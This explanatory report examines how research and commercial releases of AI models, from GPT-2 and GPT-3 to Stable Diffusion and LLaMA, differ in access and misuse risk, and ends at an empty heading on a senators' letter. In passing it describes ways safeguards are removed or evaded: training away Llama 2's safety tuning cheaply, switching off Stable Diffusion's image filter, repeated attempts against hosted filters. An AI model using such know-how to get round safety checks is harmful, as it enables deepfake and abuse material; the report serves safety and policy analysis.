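# Research Releases and Commercial Releases of AI Models: Access, Misuse and Safety Testing

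## What research and commercial releases are, and how each can lead to misuse

Releasing an AI model means making it available to people outside the organisation that built it. Developers release some models for research, so that others can study, test or build on them, usually with limits on who may use them or for what. They release others commercially, as a product or part of one. Commercial releases can be free, as some chatbots are. The distinction matters for safety because a model sent to a few thousand scientists has different users from one inside a phone app, and because developers can't always intervene when someone uses a model to cause harm.

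How a release can lead to misuse depends a lot on whether it includes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. The alternative is hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

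### Four questions behind two words

The terms "research" and "commercial" describe a release's purpose. Releases with the same purpose can differ in whether the developer provides weights or hosted access, who gets them, on what terms, and whether the developer can take them back.

Releases vary in who can use a model and on what terms. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) discusses two of Meta's language models that differ in this way. Meta let people download OPT-175B only if they applied for access. It released Llama 2 for commercial use as well, but the largest firms must seek a separate licence. A "research preview" can be a chatbot open to everyone, since the term is only a developer's label for an early version. Access to a model can also widen over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation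 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how GLM-5.3 was released in stages. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more users got access through an API. The full weights went online only after the safety evaluations were complete.

A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends almost entirely on whether it has released the weights. A provider can shut down a hosted model or block a single user, but published weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, treats research releases as a separate category in its guidance, and European and American laws make their own distinctions, but the four questions apply however a release is classified.

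### The gradient of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of these options. It sorts the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. At the first level, only the developer can access the system. The second is staged release, in which the developer releases the system gradually and studies the risks between stages. The next three are hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, and downloadable models. The sixth is fully open systems, whose training data and code are also public. Openness helps outside researchers and auditors, but it makes risks harder to control.

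Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosting or to downloads. Gating works much better with hosting, because the provider can revoke access. With downloads, it still makes the weights somewhat harder to get, but Solaiman calls it "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because researchers share things within their circles and an approved user can send the weights to someone else.

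Brammer's report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, extended the gradient by rating six risks at seven levels of access. The table gives the ratings for two of these risks. "Compliance failure" means that users break the rules set for a model and nobody can make them comply.

| Level of access | Malicious use | Compliance failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | low | low |
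| 1. Technical paper only | low | low |
| 2. Queries through an API | low-medium | low |
| 3. API with a view of some components | medium | low |
| 4. Download for approved applicants | medium-high | medium |
| 5. Download for anyone | medium-high | medium-high |
| 6. Fully open | high | high |

Rows 4 and 5 are the important ones for research releases. Brammer gives gated and ungated downloads the same rating for malicious use because gated weights can leak, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, about a week after Meta began taking applications. The ratings are based on a working group's judgement, interviews and a survey, not on counts of incidents. They also don't account for the number of users, so an API open to fifty laboratories and one open to a hundred million consumers are both at level 2.

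*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can actually use it. Access depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the system is for a given person's purpose, including whether it works in their language. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but the paper estimates that running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about $200,000, excluding servers. A closed model with a good chat window was far more accessible to most people, including malicious people with few technical skills. As the number of users grows, so do the number of potential abusers and the resources needed to police them. Hardware is becoming less of a barrier, though, and *Beyond Release* notes that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal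 computer.

### What licences and use policies can enforce

Terms of use are the easiest control for a developer to apply. A research-only licence permits study and forbids commercial use, but it need not mention harmful uses such as fraud or weapons. An acceptable use policy is a legally binding ban on a list of harmful or unwanted uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that some developers of research-only models adopt no such policy, because a ban on harmful outputs could deter researchers who try to provoke them to test the model.

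Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Developers who publish their model weights banned 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers who keep their weights closed. One explanation Klyman offers is that developers who cannot enforce a rule against individual users lose less by adding another.

A hosted provider can enforce its policy by limiting a user's queries or closing the account, though users do get around the technical checks. When users download the weights, the developer rarely learns of a breach. Even if it does, the law may not help, because restrictions on how weights are used usually take the form of a copyright licence, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

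Licence terms still have some value. Companies have lawyers who avoid legal risk, and most individuals do not want to generate prohibited material, so licences shape the behaviour of people who were already unlikely to do serious harm. Strict enforcement on hosted models also has drawbacks. The provider must monitor what users type, and enforcement can lock out researchers whose tests look like attacks.

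### How misuse happens

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents. They describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the capabilities they need and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Kinds of release are easier to compare if the chain is divided into smaller steps, in which a person gets access to a model, intends harm, gets past the safeguards, gains something they could not have got elsewhere, and is not stopped.

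A commercial release adds to the danger mainly by widening access, because it aims to make the model easy to use and to reach as many people as possible. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe a progression from a capability that exists in theory to one that people use at scale. They call it an "access ratchet" because wider access is hard to reverse. They argue that harmful use of a technique like Face2Face, which alters faces in live video, is vastly less likely as long as nobody turns it into a product.

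Developers can also vet applicants for a research release to reduce the share of users who intend harm. Commercial providers can check identities too, and screen customers against lists of known scammers or sanctioned organisations, but the more customers a provider wants, the less it can ask of each. When a developer releases a model's weights, vetting covers only the applicant, not the people to whom the applicant might pass the file.

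The safeguards differ more sharply. A hosted model has filters that check requests and answers, in addition to its trained refusals. Someone with the weights can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. Brammer cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a mid-sized Meta model, for less than $200. Larger models take more money and skill to alter, but Tse and colleagues point out that a single capable group could do this and publish the altered model for people with no particular skill to download. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. When developers offer vetted access to a hosted model, they often deliberately relax the safeguards for approved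 users, so they rely more heavily on having approved the right ones.

The last step, stopping a person who has already got through, is possible almost only with hosted access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a careful provider might do. Its hypothetical developer suspends suspicious accounts, bans repeat offenders, reports the worst cases to the authorities, pays people who report new ways round the safeguards, and retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours. None of these measures affects a downloaded copy, which leaves only barriers outside AI. For example, a person with a design for a toxin still needs the ingredients, and a propagandist still needs social media accounts that look real.

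### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what malicious people could already do with existing models and tools. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer estimate the expected harm if the model is available with its safeguards, then subtract the expected harm if it is not available. A model that repeats what a search engine already finds may appear dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge but add almost no marginal risk.

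In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, where defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake intimate images of real people, where good defences seemed hard to find. They add that the method cannot settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model.

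OpenAI's staff used the same reasoning before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. The staff relied on this comparison more than they had for earlier releases because so little can be done after an open release.

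The weak point in measuring the risk a release adds is the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines that developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can climb without any single release looking alarming. Hypothetically, if ten successive models each raised risk by 5% over the previous level, each increase would look small, but the total risk would be 63% higher. A fixed baseline, such as the world before the first of the ten models, would show the full increase.

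Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below the frontier need only light checks. They also argue that a given level of dangerous capability should count as more serious in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, so developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights.

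### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these steps trade off. A company offers a hosted product to 100 million people. A laboratory sends the weights of a similar model to 2,000 vetted researchers, and those weights may leak.

| | Hosted product | Research release, no leak | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who are malicious | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
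| Malicious people | 100,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Share stopped by safeguards | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful misusers | 500 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

The commercial release has 500 expected misusers, which is 2,500 times as many as the research release if the weights don't leak, but half as many if they do. If *p* is the chance of a leak, the research release has 0.2 + 1,000*p* expected misusers, which equals 500 when *p* ≈ 0.5. The research release is therefore safer as long as the chance of a leak is below about 50%.

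The answer depends heavily on how good the hosted safeguards are. If they stop 99.9% of malicious users, only 100 get through and the break-even chance of a leak drops to about 10%. If they stop 99%, 1,000 get through and the product is as bad as a leak that is certain to happen. The table's figure of 99.5% seems optimistic given the finding that skilled attackers succeed about half the time in ten attempts. However, that finding covers only skilled attackers, and many malicious users presumably give up after a refusal or two.

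The sum also gives all misuse equal weight, although some misuse does more harm. Someone who runs leaked weights may be more capable than the average abuser of a chatbot, and can alter the model until it refuses nothing. If each such person did five times as much harm, the break-even chance of a leak would fall to about 10% again. It also falls over time, because a provider can fix its safeguards after launch, which reduces the 500, while leaked copies keep spreading. Both columns include people who could have done the same thing with another tool, so neither measures marginal risk.

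This comparison leaves out unintentional harm, for which the product looks worse. If one in 100,000 of its users came to harm by following unsafe medical advice (another invented figure), that would be 1,000 people, twice the number of successful misusers. The same rate among 2,000 researchers would give 0.02 people. A mass-market product therefore needs tests of how it responds to ordinary and vulnerable users, which a study of attackers will not provide. Releasing weights can also cause unintentional harm. Tse and colleagues note that training a model further on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, and that a flaw in a popular base model carries over into the applications built on it, whose developers may never install the corrected version.

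### What research access is for

The argument for accepting some risk of a leak is that access to the weights lets outsiders do research they cannot do through a chat window, such as replicating experiments. A provider can change a hosted model without notice, so an experiment run in March may be impossible to repeat in June. A researcher with the weights can repeat it on the same model because their copy does not change, though this permanence is also what makes a leak so serious. Repeating the training would require the data and code as well.

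Independent researchers also often need a model's weights to scrutinize it. Some research into how a model arrives at its answers requires direct access to its parameters and internal activity, which an ordinary API does not expose. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's safety claims against the model's behavior and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. Security teams can run the model on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without sending sensitive data to a supplier.

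Tse and colleagues argue that staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, and controlled downloads keep many of the benefits of publishing weights openly, with less risk. But someone must decide in advance who should get access, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who picks researchers by field of expertise may exclude contributions that nobody foresaw.

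## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from published weights to a paid service

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types. It held back the full model for nine months, then published the weights. But in June 2020 it offered GPT-3, a much more capable successor, only as a hosted commercial service.

### Four stages in nine months

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on topics common in that text, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses that worried the company: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake content on social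 media, and automating spam and phishing.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, training data and training code, and published only a much smaller version. It did not commit to further releases at first, saying only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it announced a plan to publish larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
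|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | samples of output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | technical report, legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | a model for detecting GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of figures are still in circulation.)

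In May OpenAI judged that the medium model carried more risk of misuse than the small one but substantially less than the full one, and that many other groups could already train a similar model. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the writing needed, and the demand for beneficial uses.

Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately. By August it had four research partners, according to its six-month follow-up. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the output of fine-tuned versions. The full GPT-2 was therefore a gated research release for about six months before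 it became an open-weight one.

OpenAI already had no control over how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2. It had released the small model for researchers to experiment with, but other people made it into products. In May a developer named Adam King put the newly released models on a website where anyone could try them, and by July another developer had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2.

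### What OpenAI learned between the stages

The Cornell team first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a propagandist would work. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later compared the credibility of text from GPT-2 models of different sizes. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read either a New York Times story about North Korea or a version that GPT-2 had generated from the story's first one or two sentences. In the first round, in July 2019, 125 people read each version. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model's text scored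 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91.

OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase, 0.19 points compared with 0.65 for the one before, as a reason to publish the full model. This argument about marginal risk took as its baseline a model that OpenAI itself had published three months earlier. The increase would presumably have looked larger if measured against the small February version or against no release.

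Credible text is also not the same as persuasive text. Kreps and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell the machine's stories from human ones, yet reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. That is reassuring only up to a point. Writing for Brookings, an American think tank, the Cornell researchers noted that propaganda may aim to entrench views rather than change them, or to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. Readers in their studies sometimes noticed errors of fact or grammar and believed the story anyway. (One of the paper's three authors, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI, so this was not wholly outside evidence.)

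Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish GPT-2's writing from ordinary web text, and it caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of both machine-written and human-written posts. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so people wrote about five in every six flagged posts. If its error rate is only 0.1%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI also found that larger models' output was harder to classify, and that further training of the language model made detection less accurate. It still published the detector, but admitted that this would help people evade it.

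The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material until it produced propaganda for each ideology. When OpenAI looked for actual misuse, it saw people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but found no code written for the purpose and no instances of misuse. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This caveat is important because OpenAI could not see what people did with the published weights.

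### GPT-3 as a product

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020, running models from the GPT-3 family. It was the company's first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*), although it began as a free private beta for selected users.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights, so an API would reach more small businesses. A hosted service would also let the company respond to misuse it had not foreseen.

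Developers building on GPT-3 had to pass a review before their applications went live. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how risky and open-ended the application was, and what the developer would do about misuse. It worried most about applications that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. A design was safer if, for example, a person checked the output, or the developer limited its length and filtered its content. OpenAI said it would cut off uses that caused harm or were meant to, including harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation and spam. It said it would also cut off applications with too few protections against misuse by their own users.

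Access widened over the next 17 months. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications used GPT-3 by March 2021. The waiting list ended on 18 November 2021, which OpenAI (2021) attributed to progress with its safeguards. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, monitored use and offered developers a free content filter. It also banned some content, such as adult material, because its systems could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses.

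### Why the paid service was easier to control

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 but had found no such cases with GPT-2, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). GPT-3 was more capable, which may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI could also see how people were using it.

OpenAI often saw misuse it had not prepared for. It had concentrated on political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. The provider of a hosted service can correct a wrong guess like this fairly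 easily by changing the rules for everyone, whereas OpenAI had to guess right about GPT-2 before publishing it.

In a later submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two successors to GPT-3. It argued that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this, but the argument seems right. However, a hacker who loses an account can still move to another model.

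OpenAI could control how GPT-3 was used because it hosted the model, not because it charged for access. It could also have monitored use and withdrawn access if it had offered a free API to academics. Charging did provide money for reviewing and monitoring, and it gave the company a reason to keep the weights private.

The commercial route had its own weakness. OpenAI admitted that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. A developer who might later sell a research model has to prepare for customers before training it, because filters and account bans applied afterwards don't change what the model learned.

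### Objections to both releases

Some critics thought the fear of GPT-2 was exaggerated, and later events supported their view. Two recent master's graduates recreated the model, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), and OpenAI then released the original, with no visible wave of machine-written propaganda afterwards. OpenAI had said from the start that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right, and presented the decision as an experiment that would help with later, stronger models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

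In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone add a caution about the sceptics' reasoning. Even if nobody has misused a capability yet, it is hard to tell how close somebody is to doing so, since the remaining work might be a year of engineering or only a simple website. They also describe an "attention hazard", in which publicity about a harmful use gives people the idea. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 carried that risk, though public concern can also spur work on defences.

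Another objection was that delay hindered academics more than well-funded attackers. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A government with a propaganda budget could presumably have done the same, while an academic without that much computing power had to wait or become a partner. Stanford researchers argued in 2021 that harms from well-resourced attackers should count for little in a decision about release, because such attackers can build their own models. They were more concerned with harm from people who can use a model but not make one, such as spammers, writers of fake reviews and students who cheat, but thought the benefits of release outweighed that harm too.

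OpenAI conceded in its first announcement that others could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could publish one at first and give everybody more time to discuss the consequences. There is some evidence that others followed its example. Hugging Face, which develops language software, adopted a similar staged approach, as did a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But the extra time was short, because by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its plan partly to give the field a full test case.

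The API made the problem worse for researchers. OpenAI ran an academic access programme for GPT-3, but by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting only a very limited number at first, with priority for work on fairness and representation. Researchers on other subjects could do little but wait, and even those admitted did not receive the weights.

### A neutral board for early access

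In both releases, OpenAI chose who saw its models early. The Stanford researchers warned that a developer that does this invites accusations of favouritism and of managing its product's public image. Testers may also fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The researchers proposed outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, deciding who takes part. A board could choose people from a wider range of disciplines and parts of society than a company would, and testers would not depend on the goodwill of the company they were testing.

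By 2022, Meta released models fairly openly, OpenAI sold access, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. That year, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access. A developer would announce which models were available for study, and a researcher would submit two or three pages on the project's aims, the access it needed and its possible harms. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the application, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay.

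The developer would still make the final decision, a large retreat from the 2021 idea, in which the neutral party chose. Liang and colleagues relied on openness instead, since a developer that overruled the board would do so publicly. They also thought the reviewers' discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind. They wanted to keep developers on the board because they thought a board without them might achieve less and lose touch with reality, but they also thought one dominated by developers would not earn public trust.

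The proposal also included an alternative to publishing weights or selling access, in which a developer hosts the weights on computers it controls and lets researchers work on them there. Researchers can then study the model more deeply than through an ordinary API, while the developer keeps oversight.

Workload would have been a problem for the board that Liang and colleagues proposed. If 20,000 people applied to study a model like GPT-3, assigning three reviewers to each application would mean 60,000 reviews, and Liang and colleagues themselves wanted to start small. The board would also have covered only research access, not products or testing with users, so it would have had no say over the companies, such as Reddit and Quizlet, that OpenAI admitted to GPT-3's private beta.

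## Stable Diffusion and LLaMA: research-only weights that leaked

In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, sent the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion to approved researchers under a research-only licence. Meta did the same with the language model LLaMA in February 2023. Both sets of weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about a week later.

### Twelve days of research access

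Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, and Stability AI supplied the computers that trained it. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the model needed only a consumer graphics card and a few seconds per image, so anyone with the weights could run it at home. More than 10,000 people had already tested it, making 1.7 million images a day. On 10 August, Stability AI said it would give the model to about 1,000 researchers, according to the technology magazine ActuIA.

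The terms for those researchers were a few lines long. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) includes both these terms and the licence that replaced them. Recipients could use the weights only for research. They could not share the weights without the authors' consent, and they could not distribute harmful or dehumanising content made with them. On the project's page, the developers said they were limiting access to prevent misuse while they prepared a public release.

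The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the Stable Diffusion leak and the first celebrity deepfakes to 17 August. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, quoted in Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022), found several 4chan threads devoted to AI-made pictures of nude celebrities. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". It was not surprising. If each of 1,000 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on a file, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

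On 22 August the developers released the weights to the public. The new licence was worldwide, free and irrevocable, and allowed commercial use. It banned eleven kinds of use, including exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. It did not name sexual images of adults, though the bans on harassment and illegal uses would cover many of them. The licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which the developers had no obvious way to do on someone else's computer. It let anyone build products on the weights, but the project's page still called them "research artifacts" and advised against doing so without more safety measures.

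The leak therefore made the weights public five days before the developers were going to release them anyway. Very little of the abuse described below can be blamed on the leak, so it is evidence about openly published weights.

### Safeguards that users could remove

Stability AI included a classifier that blocked explicit images. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company said users could readily adjust the classifier and were responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that anyone who downloaded the system could switch the classifier off. They found no public report that the company had tested the model for sexual deepfakes, although it had many beta testers. The training data also included pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

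OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, but only as a hosted service. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data, had outsiders attack the model, blocked celebrities' names and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got the model to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. The contrast with Stable Diffusion is large, although outsiders can't see most of what happens on a hosted service, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than a count would be.

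Stable Diffusion was not very good at depicting private individuals when it came out, and its early abusers mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a person's face from three to five photographs. Many people now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. A test of the model as released in August would have missed much of this danger unless the testers had also tried to extend it.

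Stability AI tried to prevent some of the worst content with an update in July 2023, but Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* notes that users can remove the new protections or keep using an older version.

### Counting sexual deepfakes

Nobody can count the images people make on their own computers, so researchers have counted the altered models people share, the requests they post and the images that appear in public.

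Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. The tag almost always meant a model of a real, identifiable person. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, and one user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Users could make such a model with as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

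The researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a rival model whose weights were published in August 2024. Deepfake models made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of the deepfake models in the sample, 96% depicted women. Within five months, Flux's deepfake models had about 720,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as Stable Diffusion's 760,000. If Stable Diffusion could have been withdrawn in 2024, many of these users would probably have moved to Flux.

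These figures don't show how many models people used for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", but uploaders have a reason to omit such tags because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people. The researchers generated no images to check, and they could not see models that people share privately.

Requests give a better idea of what people want. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied Civitai's "bounties", in which users offer payment for a model or an image. They collected 4,847 requests from the program's first 14 months, used a language model to flag possible deepfake requests, and had a person check each flagged request. That left 323 requests for depictions of real people, or about 7%. Some were for explicit material despite the site's rules, and female celebrities were the most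 frequent targets.

The best evidence about the images themselves comes from 4chan, the board where Stable Diffusion leaked. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from its section for adult requests between January and March 2026. They used software to find explicit images and then to identify the 15,902 that AI had made or altered. They added all 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-made sexual content, bringing the total to 24,105 files.

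A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stable Diffusion figure includes SDXL, a later and better version, so we can't use it to work out how many people still use the 2022 weights.

About 56% of the files depicted people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put the share at under 5%, and Cui and colleagues interpreted the difference as a shift towards abusing people the users know. Part of the difference must come from where the studies looked, since one site in the earlier research only accepted deepfakes of celebrities. The shift is still plausible because early methods needed many photographs of the target, while newer ones need only one.

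Taking models down has not worked well. Nearly all the explicit models that 4chan users shared were on a single archive site, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once.

Hosted products can do at least as much damage as open weights. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with roughly 590 a day on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough because it sets a whole service against one forum, and "sexualised" is a looser category than "explicit". But it suggests that a product with weak safeguards and many users can produce more of these images than a community of hobbyists. However, xAI can at least change or switch off its image generator.

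### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view child sexual abuse imagery in order to have it removed from the internet. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Girls appeared in 97% of the images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

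Analysts found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that these counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. They may therefore overstate growth, but they certainly understate the total, because offenders also trade material through encrypted networks and keep it offline. The IWF doesn't publish a breakdown by model, so the share made with Stable Diffusion is unknown.

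Its analysts call models that run on the offender's own machine "the tool of choice", because they accept any request and no company monitors their use. Some dark web forums ban users who try to make this material with hosted services such as Grok, for fear that the provider could trace them. In December 2025 one forum offered 202 specialised models, some imitating known victims. This is fairly direct evidence that monitoring deters some of the worst offenders, and that they look for weights they can run themselves to avoid it.

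### How LLaMA got out

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and that the largest was competitive with the best models of the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did not find LLaMA's performance exceptional. But researchers could get its weights, unlike those of comparable models.

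Researchers applied for the LLaMA weights through a form, and Meta decided case by case. It said it would consider academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research labs. Successful applicants accepted a licence that prohibited commercial use, then downloaded the weights.

On 3 March a 4chan user posted a torrent link to LLaMA's weights, which let people download them in pieces from each other's computers. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's download instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. CSET called the leak predictable and judged that it made LLaMA the most powerful model "in the wild".

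Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or helped people get them, and GitHub removed a tool that automated the download. But torrents have no central server holding the files, so copies kept circulating. Meta defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It said that it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

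By then other people were already building on the model. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In mid-March a Stanford team released Alpaca, which they made by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers they had generated with an OpenAI model. They put the cost at under $600. Alpaca followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, though less reliably. It was the kind of academic work Meta had wanted to encourage, and a university team could presumably have got the weights without the leak.

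### The senators' letter

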